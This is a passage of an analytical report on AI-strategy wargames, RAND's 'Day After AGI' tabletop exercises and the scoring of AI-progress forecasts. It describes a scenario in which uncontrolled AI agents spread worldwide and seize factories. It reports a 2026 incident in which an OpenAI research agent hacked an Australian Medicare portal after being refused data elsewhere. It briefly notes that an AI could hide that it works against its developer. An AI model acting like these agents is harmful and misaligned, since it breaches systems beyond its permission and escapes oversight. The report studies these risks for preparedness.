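For a result that could easily go either way, *s* is about 50 percentage points. Suppose *b* is 10 points. The table gives the typical error in percentage points, for one model and for the same number of runs divided among four models with unrelated biases:

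| Total runs | One model | Four models |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 5 |

Running a single model more than a hundred times adds almost nothing except false precision. Using more models helps, but real models probably share some biases because developers train them on much of the same text.

Comparing two versions of a game is safer if the model's bias affects both equally. A model that always makes treaties look 20 percentage points too likely to succeed will still give the right difference between a cautious America and a cautious China. But the comparison fails when the bias depends on the factor that changes between versions. In Payne's games, deadlines coincided with many fewer wins for Claude and many more for GPT-5.2, so a researcher who studied only Claude could have drawn the opposite conclusion about the effect of time pressure from one who studied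 only GPT-5.2.

Games played by AI models are more useful for finding where a plan fails than for estimating how often it works. A strategist could have several models play "Optimal China" in games that start nine months, eighteen months and three years before superintelligence, under different referees. If China usually gets a deal with the eighteen-month start, she could run that version with human players and ask them what China offered that it couldn't have offered in nine months.

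## Crisis simulations for government officials

Senior officials can seldom spare four hours for a wargame. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises take two hours and need no preparation, so RAND can repeat them with many groups. Ten to sixteen people typically act as a committee of the US National Security Council and advise the president on a crisis involving advanced AI. When RAND began publishing results in October 2025, Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios.

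Smith and colleagues ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025.

### Two turns and a reveal

A facilitator plays the national security adviser and leads the discussion. The participants play the committee's other members. Each represents the interests of an assigned office but doesn't have to imitate the person who holds it now.

In turn 1, an expert briefs the committee on an attack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. The committee discusses its aims and the options its fictional staff prepared, then recommends a response.

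Turn 2 is set a week later. The attackers turn out to be AI agents that nobody controls. They have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and their goals are unknown. Participants make new recommendations and review their earlier ones. In some runs, the facilitator also asks them to work backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented it. Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts later compare the notes from different runs.

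Most of the participants were not officials:

| Run | Current or former top officials | Current or former government staff | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| All runs | 7 | 10 | 33 |

Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, 15 of them junior. Eleven of the 17 officials were in the fourth run, so the other three runs mostly show how analysts think a government should respond. It is hard to tell whether officials respond differently, because Smith and colleagues report the four runs together and made small changes to the scenario and options between runs to sharpen the discussion.

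### Choosing a response before knowing the culprit

The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had gone rogue, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The first and last responses conflicted, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help.

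They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres. In other cyber crisis games, described in a report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure whether a government was behind the attack. So officials can act on a wrong diagnosis, but they can also respond too late because they are waiting to be sure of the cause.

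An invented example shows how an exercise could detect either mistake. Suppose China and a rogue AI are the only suspects, and a participant scores each possible outcome out of 100:

| Response | If China did it | If a rogue AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against China | 80 | 0 |
| Ask China to help lock down networks | 10 | 80 |
| Strengthen defences and wait for evidence | 50 | 50 |

By her own scores, she should mobilise only if she thinks the chance that China did it is above about 63%, ask for China's help only if it is below about 43%, and wait if it is in between. If she says 50% and recommends mobilising, she has contradicted her own scores, and the organisers can point this out before anyone learns who did it.

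The same scores also show the value of identifying the attacker. Knowing for certain would raise her expected score from 50 to 80 if she starts at 50%, but only from 72 to 80 if she starts at 90%. Participants in every run wanted the government to invest in faster attribution. The value of faster attribution depends on how unsure they were, and Smith and colleagues report no probabilities.

The look back in turn 2 is also unreliable without a written record, because people who have learned that an AI was responsible may sincerely remember having suspected it all along. If each participant privately wrote down a probability for every suspect and a preferred response before the discussion, the organisers could see who had blamed the wrong suspect, and how confidently. They could also see whether the discussion had made the group more certain without giving it any new evidence.

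Even then, they shouldn't treat the reveal as a real outcome. The scenario's writers chose the culprit, and anyone invited to a "Day After AGI" exercise has more reason to suspect AI than they would in a real attack. A good score might only show that a participant guessed the writers' plan. The organisers could write several endings and pick one at random after turn 1. They would then learn how well each group's early decisions held up under different culprits, and how readily people changed course.

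### A list of needs

Participants in all four runs wanted to shut down infected machines and disconnect vulnerable infrastructure. They doubted that the government could do this selectively, or that it knew which systems to disconnect first. They also wanted a response plan, and thought that the United States had neither developed one nor built the means to carry it out. An official with the right access could check whether this is true of the real government, and the participants best placed to know were in the fourth run.

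RAND wanted to learn which questions people would try to answer in such a crisis, which capabilities they would wish for and which plans they would want ready, rather than to test plans. The exercise suits that purpose, and a wide range of participants helps.

Smith and colleagues report that participants listed seven capabilities, including secure communications, backup systems for finance and food, and ways to counterattack a rogue AI. Participants could add to the list without having to choose between capabilities or show that any would work. Options for the counterattack ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. There was no referee to decide what happened next, so neither option could fail in the exercise.

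Participants' plans depended on at least one assumption that seems to have gone largely unchallenged, which was that they could rely on their communications. In every run, they responded to the rogue AI with measures that required large-scale coordination among companies, foreign governments and others. Smith and colleagues mention only one run in which anyone objected that the AI would probably have compromised the communications they needed. If a facilitator had announced in turn 2 that the telephones were unreliable, every group would have had to deal with the problem.

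Girven makes broader claims for the exercises, including that they can help governments "stress-test assumptions" and that they reveal how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up. The published design can support the first claim when a participant happens to raise the right objection. It doesn't support the second, because nobody can judge the quality of a decision that has no consequences.

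Smith and colleagues propose next steps that would make the exercise more of a test. In future runs, some participants may be able to identify the attacker quickly, or may face the same attack with better-protected infrastructure. Others may receive finished response plans to criticise. If RAND randomly gave half the groups fast attribution and they took as long to agree as the other groups, faster attribution would look less valuable than the participants had supposed.

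### The scenario shapes the requests

Other exercises using RAND's method have produced similar lists. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of a scenario in which China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and an American company then asks for government support, claiming to have built it already. The virus exercises by Shenk and colleagues begin with an accidental release. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers in each exercise. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model with government backing, to carry out cyberattacks.

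| Scenario | Problem in the story | A main request from participants |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Nobody knows who attacked | Faster attribution |
| Two Moonshots | Nobody can confirm the claims about AGI | Government expertise to assess them |
| Viral Uplift | An escaped virus causes a pandemic | Biological surveillance and early warning |
| FlowGPT | Only the developer can assess the model's risks | Independent technical expertise |

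In each case, participants asked for something that would have solved the problem the scenario writers had given them. Their requests may be sensible, but the case for them would be stronger if groups facing different problems asked for the same thing. RAND plans to look for such patterns across scenarios, and the two requests for technical expertise in the table may be one.

In the Two Moonshots runs, participants' advice also depended heavily on what they already believed. Those who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage for an understanding with China. The discussion showed which beliefs the advice depended on, which is useful for anyone who later has to weigh that advice, but the scenario could not show which group was right.

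The European scenario comes closer to testing a plan. In turn 1, ministers could pressure FlowGPT's developer, though this meant turning against a company the state had funded. Turn 2 introduced an equally capable rival model with few safeguards. It was open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run it, so ministers lost the leverage they had relied on. This would show participants why a plan to control the danger through one company would fail.

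In Canada, the research institute CIGI and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day exercise in spring 2025. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* presents the findings as preliminary but urges governments to act immediately on the most challenging scenarios. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* that members of the US Congress responded to simulated AI-enabled cyberattacks by China during a Taiwan crisis. A lawmaker who has practised only that scenario might be quicker to blame China for an attack by a rogue AI. Curi (2026) reports in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that AI companies have been preparing for a public revolt against AI.

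### Crimson Contagion and COVID-19

It is too early to say whether governments will act on the AI exercises, but pandemic exercises have a longer record. In August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a four-day exercise involving 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists spread a new flu virus from China, and officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill, according to HuffPost.

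HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) describes serious gaps in the response. HHS was supposed to lead it but had no way to direct other departments. It would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and other supplies. The country couldn't make enough masks, needles or protective equipment, and worldwide shortages would prevent imports. States didn't know which channels to use to request information from the federal government.

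HHS dated the report January 2020, and COVID-19 soon exposed many of the same problems. *Biodefense*, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that officials and health experts had complained about coordination, supplies and inconsistent federal guidance early in the pandemic. Almost any large exercise will reveal some poor coordination, so the more specific warning about masks and protective equipment was more impressive.

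The findings led to few changes before the pandemic. HHS officials told GAO they had been too busy responding to COVID-19 to address the findings, and officials at FEMA, the federal disaster agency, said they hadn't been able to put solutions in place in time. HuffPost cites New York Times reporting that the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons.

Neglect explains only part of this. The pandemic started only about five months after the exercise, far too little time to build a domestic mask industry. But some problems needed only a better document. The exercise had shown that the federal pandemic plan didn't explain how the government would organise itself with HHS in charge. In March 2020, agencies issued an adapted plan with options for this. Since they managed to write it during an emergency, they could probably have written it earlier.

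GAO identified 74 biological exercises involving more than one federal agency between 2009 and 2019, but could get detailed information on only 42 of them. For some of the others, the agency had never written a report or could no longer find one. GAO also examined 19 reports on exercises and real outbreaks, which described 155 problems affecting more than one department, and 106 of these concerned coordination or sharing information. Similar problems kept appearing throughout the decade, and the agencies did not routinely work together to look for patterns in the results.

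GAO did not choose the 19 reports at random, so they can't show how common each problem was. But an agency that reads only its own latest report can easily mistake a ten-year-old problem for a new one.

In 2021, GAO made 16 recommendations for fixing this, to be carried out through a federal biodefence committee. GAO later closed all 16 as "no longer valid" because a 2022 national strategy had abolished the committee without transferring its responsibilities to another body. The White House now leads the work and may have made some of the same improvements in other ways, but nobody implemented the recommendations as written.

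The same could happen to RAND's lists. Smith and colleagues don't assign any of the seven capabilities to an agency or set a deadline for it. Someone checking in 2028 whether the exercises had made a difference would need to know who was supposed to build the shutdown system, and by when.

### The Medicare portal

In a real incident in 2026, an AI agent broke into a government system. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it obtained both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

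Documents that the government later gave to parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges into a timeline, show how slowly the news travelled:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
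| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that the agent may also have compromised three other government systems.

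The breach did far less harm than the attack in Robot Insurgency, so it can't show how a government would handle a catastrophe. But it does show that a government may not know anything has happened, a difficulty that the scenario's opening leaves out. RAND's participants faced a visible attack by an unknown attacker, whereas the Australian government learned of the breach only after the developer had identified the culprit. Faster attribution would have made little difference. A rule requiring OpenAI to report the breach promptly could have alerted the government weeks earlier, and better monitoring of the portal might have alerted it even sooner.

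The European exercises came closer to this problem. Participants found that governments depended on whatever the developer chose to share, and they wanted arrangements for getting information from AI companies in a crisis. RAND published that finding on July 1, twelve days after the breach and ten weeks before OpenAI told Australia. It is only one match among many findings, but the weakness is specific, and a real event then exposed it.

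The breach prompted a government taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the case for an AI safety law that ministers want to introduce in 2027. This fits Smith and colleagues' expectation that American policy on AGI will develop mainly through crises. If they are right, exercises may be most useful for preparing plans that officials can adopt once an incident makes them willing to act.

Part of the Australian case would also make a cheap drill. OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for tips from the public, where it went unnoticed for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Any government could send a realistic warning to a similar inbox without telling the staff, and measure how long it takes to reach a minister. If officials wrote down their guesses beforehand, they could see how far off they were.

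## Scoring forecasts of AI progress against events

Organisers of forecasting tournaments score predictions about AI against events, though they may wait years for an outcome. They have now scored enough forecasts to show that most panels expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, at least on tasks that are easy to measure.

### From a belief to a question

A strategist might believe that AI won't be able to do a full day's skilled work by itself before 2030. Nobody can score that belief as stated, because people would disagree about what counts as a day's work. METR publishes a measurable substitute called the time horizon. METR times human experts on software tasks, then works out how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below a chosen level, such as 80%.

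In the spring of 2026, forecasters estimated when a model would reach 80% success on tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The median expert gave even odds of this happening by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

Events can prove any of these dates wrong, but a strategist who adopts the question leaves out part of what she originally believed. The question covers only software, allows one failure in five, and doesn't address whether an employer would trust the model with the work. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) makes the same criticism of tournaments in general, that their clear-cut questions don't reflect how messy real situations are.

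Some assumptions can't be scored directly or through a substitute question. Many plans depend on a company noticing if its AI is working against it, but an AI that hid this successfully would leave no evidence. Organisers could ask how many such incidents companies will report by 2028, but a low count might mean either that the models were safe or that the companies were bad at detecting trouble, which have opposite implications for the plan. Organisers tend to avoid questions like this, so forecasters have no track record on them.

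Another solution is to appoint a judge. One question in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. This should be easy to settle, although the answer will depend on his opinion. Superforecasters put the chance that he will at 1%, and experts put it at 9%.

### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 subject experts. The organisers rewarded them for forecasting accurately and for writing arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The arguments did little to bring the two groups' forecasts closer. Everyone stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

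In September 2025 the organisers published scores for the 38 questions that events had settled by the middle of that year, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The table shows the probability that each group had given to four AI results that then occurred:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
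| Score reached on MMLU, a set of exam questions | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad, the superforecasters' Brier score is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. The scores look similar even though the experts had thought the result nearly four times as likely. A planner who prepared for anything with at least a 5% chance would have prepared for the gold medal under the experts' forecast but not under the superforecasters'.

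Like the puzzle players' failures, the four misses weren't independent. The same advances in language models led to all of them, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

There had been similar surprises before. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in 2021 in which professional forecasters underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters underestimated progress again in his follow-up contest for 2023, and AI experts were even less accurate. In the 2022 tournament the experts were more accurate than the forecasters, so a planner can't simply trust one group over the other.

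General caution doesn't explain these errors, because the same tournament's participants expected too much of climate technology:

| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, in tonnes a year | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

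In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, which may partly explain why the two groups' overall accuracy was almost identical.

Cheaper hydrogen and carbon capture require companies to build plants, whereas a developer can raise a test score by releasing a new model. This difference may explain why the errors went in opposite directions, but two climate questions are too few to establish that. If the explanation is right, plans that need AI to advance slowly and something physical to arrive quickly are at risk on both counts. One example is a treaty that depends on new equipment for inspecting data centres.

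### Competing with a ruler

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two very simple algorithms. One assumed that nothing would change. The other, trend extrapolation, assumed that past trends would continue, so a score that had risen by ten points a year would rise by another ten the next year.

Individual participants did not forecast better than either of two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the existing trend, though they did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still only weak evidence that the median was better than assuming no change, and none that it was better than extending the trend. Similarly, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) points out that a long-term study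 of politics found experts' predictions worse than crude extrapolation.

The choice of questions helped the algorithms. Many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and an algorithm that always predicts "the same as before" does well on those without any insight. So the comparison doesn't show that extending a trend line is the best way to forecast AI. Extending the line is still a good first test of a forecast that departs from the trend. A planner whose plan depends on progress slowing in 2027, for example, should be able to name what will slow it.

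Short-range accuracy didn't help identify whose views about extinction to trust. The organisers sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100, and every correlation was close to zero. A real connection could easily have gone undetected, because accuracy differed little between the groups and 38 questions give a noisy measure of skill. Still, nobody can currently use a forecaster's accuracy score to dismiss their estimate of the risk, whether high or low.

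### Forecasters who expected fast progress

The superforecasters of 2022 mostly weren't AI specialists. A very different group answered a later survey by the AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI. Around the start of 2025, the survey's 421 respondents predicted what would happen by the end of the year. Most had some experience in AI, though usually no more than five years. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

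Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published the results:

| Measure | At the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
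| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The first two forecasts were almost exact, and among the tests only the Cybench forecast was badly wrong. Some respondents had an easier job than the table shows, because the organisers updated the survey's starting figures several weeks after it opened. By then, OpenAI's o3 model had raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 72%.

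Even this group, which expected faster progress than almost anyone, forecast far too little revenue. The starting figure was out of date, but that explains only a little of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue actually grew by a factor of about 4.8. Epoch AI thinks some people went wrong on Cybench because they didn't extend the existing trend, but extending the revenue trend would still have produced a forecast that was much too low.

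The survey also included four questions about whether OpenAI would raise its danger ratings for its own models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three resolved "yes". The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. The fourth question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI removed that category from its framework.

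The weapons question hurt respondents' scores the most. Many doubted that a model could invent a truly new threat, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But the higher rating would also apply if a model gave meaningful help, which researchers call "uplift", to somebody with only basic training, and they didn't expect this either. Epoch AI notes that superforecasters and biology experts had drastically underestimated uplift in an earlier study, apparently *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025. An error shared by superforecasters, biologists and AI enthusiasts is more worrying than the same error in one group, because they have little else in common.

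But respondents had to predict a company's rating as well as the danger, and some lowered their forecasts because they expected OpenAI to be reluctant to report bad news. A low forecast therefore doesn't always mean that the respondent thought the models were harmless.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate over the year as people who expected them later. This can happen because two forecasters can agree about next year's test scores but disagree completely about whether high scores mean that AI can do a job. One year of test results isn't enough to determine who is right.

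### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

With one-off surveys, years pass between a mistaken forecast and the next one. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which will run until 2028. It collects monthly forecasts from more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include professors, economists, policy researchers and staff of the main AI companies. They also explain their reasoning, which can show why a forecast failed.

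Several forecasts already look wrong. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had together already solved three. The jump is less dramatic in those terms, but AI still reached within weeks a score that the median expert had expected to take five years.

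The spring 2026 survey produced a similar result. When it opened on 20 April, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median member of the public predicted 3 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This already exceeded the public's forecast, and an increase of another 18 minutes by the end of the year would match the experts'.

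A forecast's score can depend heavily on the rule for settling the question. For example, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. These are famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, in September 2026, about a year after the experts answered.

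If the organisers go by the proof, the 10% forecast scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. If they wait for the prize, the answer for 2027 is "no" and the same forecast scores 0.01. The prize's rules require a wait of at least two years after publication, and many of the forecasters who gave low probabilities thought this made 2027 almost impossible whatever AI could do. Someone who wrote 10% because of the waiting period might have thought AI was very capable, but a strategist couldn't tell that from the number alone.

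People who gave high probabilities often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. People who gave low ones pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. At that rate, the chance that anyone would solve another between the survey and the end of 2027 was about 9%. The median expert's 10% was therefore roughly what someone would have forecast from the historical record if AI didn't exist.

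The panel has slowly raised its estimate of AI's likely impact by 2040. Between the summer of 2025 and the following spring, the experts' average rating on a ten-level scale rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The median expert still expects it to take until 2050, if it ever happens, for a majority of the panel to agree that AGI exists. A strategist can cite this panel to support a distant date or the AI Futures Project to support a near one, so it is worth asking whether she chose her source before she saw its dates.

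### What "23%" meant

LEAP's best-known early result came from a question that laid out detailed scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and compresses years of research into days or weeks. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper on the first surveys, originally reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

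Two readers noticed that the experts had answered a different question. The survey asked what percentage of panel members would choose each description in 2030. This isn't a probability, and very different beliefs can lead to the same answer:

| Forecaster's belief | Chance of rapid progress | Share of panel choosing "rapid" if it happens | Share choosing it otherwise | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
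| Rapid progress is possible, and the panel will mostly recognise it | 20% | 80% | 10% | 24% |
| Rapid progress won't happen, but some of the panel will say it has | 0% | Irrelevant | 24% | 24% |

The first answer is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%. The institute's researchers corrected the report, which now describes the figure as a predicted share of the panel. They defended the question because it can be scored, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. That is a fair reason to ask it. But at least one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too, so the 23% is hard to interpret.

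One reader also objected to the choice of scenarios, because even the slow one had robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some homes. Anyone who expected less progress than that still had to choose "slow", which could make rapid progress seem like the far end of a range that everybody accepted.

The researchers correctly replied that the report's main findings also rested on other evidence, but newspapers and policy papers tend to quote a single number. A simple fix would be to ask each person for two figures, the probability of rapid progress and the share of the panel they expect to choose it. Only the second can be scored, but a large gap between the two would reveal a misunderstanding.

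### AI systems as forecasters

Strategists can now ask AI for forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters, where lower is better. If the trend continued linearly, AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026. In February 2026, the median superforecaster on the LEAP panel expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert expected it by 2030.

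In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The straight-line extrapolation had come closer than the panel's forecast, although the panel was predicting that AI would outperform superforecasters and the institute reported only parity.

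Good Judgment, which has a stake in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the announcement. Its article *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from 2024, so the AI systems were compared with a statistical adjustment of old results. The institute agrees that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's earlier article, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, argues that many of the questions cover topics like financial data, where access to data helps a machine more than judgment would.

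Half of the benchmark's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters can see the market's price when they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared the forecasters with someone who copied that price. Of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark, 442 did worse than the copier, and none did clearly better after correcting for the number of comparisons. The best AI system and the superforecasters' median came close to the copier. As with trend extrapolation, a forecaster can look impressive until compared with a baseline that requires no judgment.

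Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving people and AI systems the same new questions. Its ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best AI systems by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in the spring of 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. The last gap was far too small to be significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. A team of all 274 AI systems did worse than the team of ten, trailing the professionals by 12 points. In September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest, for the first time (Hindustan Times, 2026, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

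*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) points out that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. A planner could use AI systems to get a good outside estimate for every measurable assumption in her plan in an afternoon. She should write down her own estimates first. If she puts an assumption at 70% and a system with a strong record gives 15%, she has either found an optimistic assumption or has information the system lacks, which she should be able to state.

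However, strategists mostly need answers to conditional questions, such as whether China would pause AI development if the United States did. Alexander puts answering these first among the abilities that researchers have yet to establish in AI forecasters. Human answers are hard to score too, because if the United States never pauses, nobody can check the forecast about China's response. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute has started to ask its human panel for estimates of AI-related harm under several scenarios of AI progress. At most one of those scenarios will happen, so most of the estimates can't be checked against events.

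### What the scores mean for plans

These results most undermine plans that depend on AI taking a long time to reach some measurable skill. An official who had read the late-2025 forecast for hard programming problems might have scheduled a safeguard for 2030, when the median expert expected a score of 33%, and would have been about five years late. It is safer to have the safeguard ready by the earliest date that a well-informed minority of forecasters takes seriously, because the median has so often been too late.

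The record supports wider ranges with more weight on early dates, but it would be a mistake to assume that everything will happen sooner. The AI Digest's respondents forecast higher SWE-bench scores than were achieved, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred. Putting more weight on early dates is awkward for a planner, who has to prepare for an early arrival and may then have to explain why it didn't come.

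Plans that count on slow adoption or a shortage of money also look weaker. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because regulation and other obstacles delay its use. He was talking about driverless cars and may well be right about them. But three companies' revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, which doesn't look like slow adoption.

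The AI Digest's respondents expected about three times as many Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem as actually did. This gives campaigners who expect public alarm to force governments to act some reason to worry. It is fairly weak evidence, though, because people can be very worried about AI and still put the cost of living first.

Tournament scores have not settled whether training can reliably give a superintelligent system the goals its developers want, or whether a government would keep to a pause once it suspected a rival of cheating. Even the link between AI's test scores and its ability to do research is uncertain. Epoch AI points out that the tasks in RE-Bench are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike real AI research, so AI can outscore human experts on them without being able to replace a research team.

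A strategist whose plan needs five quiet years and an honest AI could therefore study all these results, cut the five years to two, and think she had tested the plan. She would not have tested her assumption that the AI is honest. The 2022 tournament's next batch of questions won't help her much, because they resolve in 2030, three years after the AI Futures Project expects AI to outperform the best human researchers.

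## Making opposed forecasters argue

Forecasters who disagree about what AI will do by 2100 can't wait for events to prove one of them right, so organisers can make them argue and see whether either side changes its mind. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in its 2022 tournament by putting experts and superforecasters in mixed teams and paying them to be persuasive. In 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what evidence would change their minds.

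### Paid persuasion

The tournament's organisers could not score forecasts about 2100 in time to pay people for accuracy, so they also asked participants to predict each other's forecasts. They offered bonuses to those who did this accurately and also wrote persuasive arguments. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion.

At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few people had changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

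Several participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. One recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their own reasoning. Their teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted to set up calls because they had never seen a written comment thread change anyone's views on something so complicated. A third suspected that strong team identities had made both sides more stubborn. Experts also dropped out at a higher rate than superforecasters, 51% against 19%.

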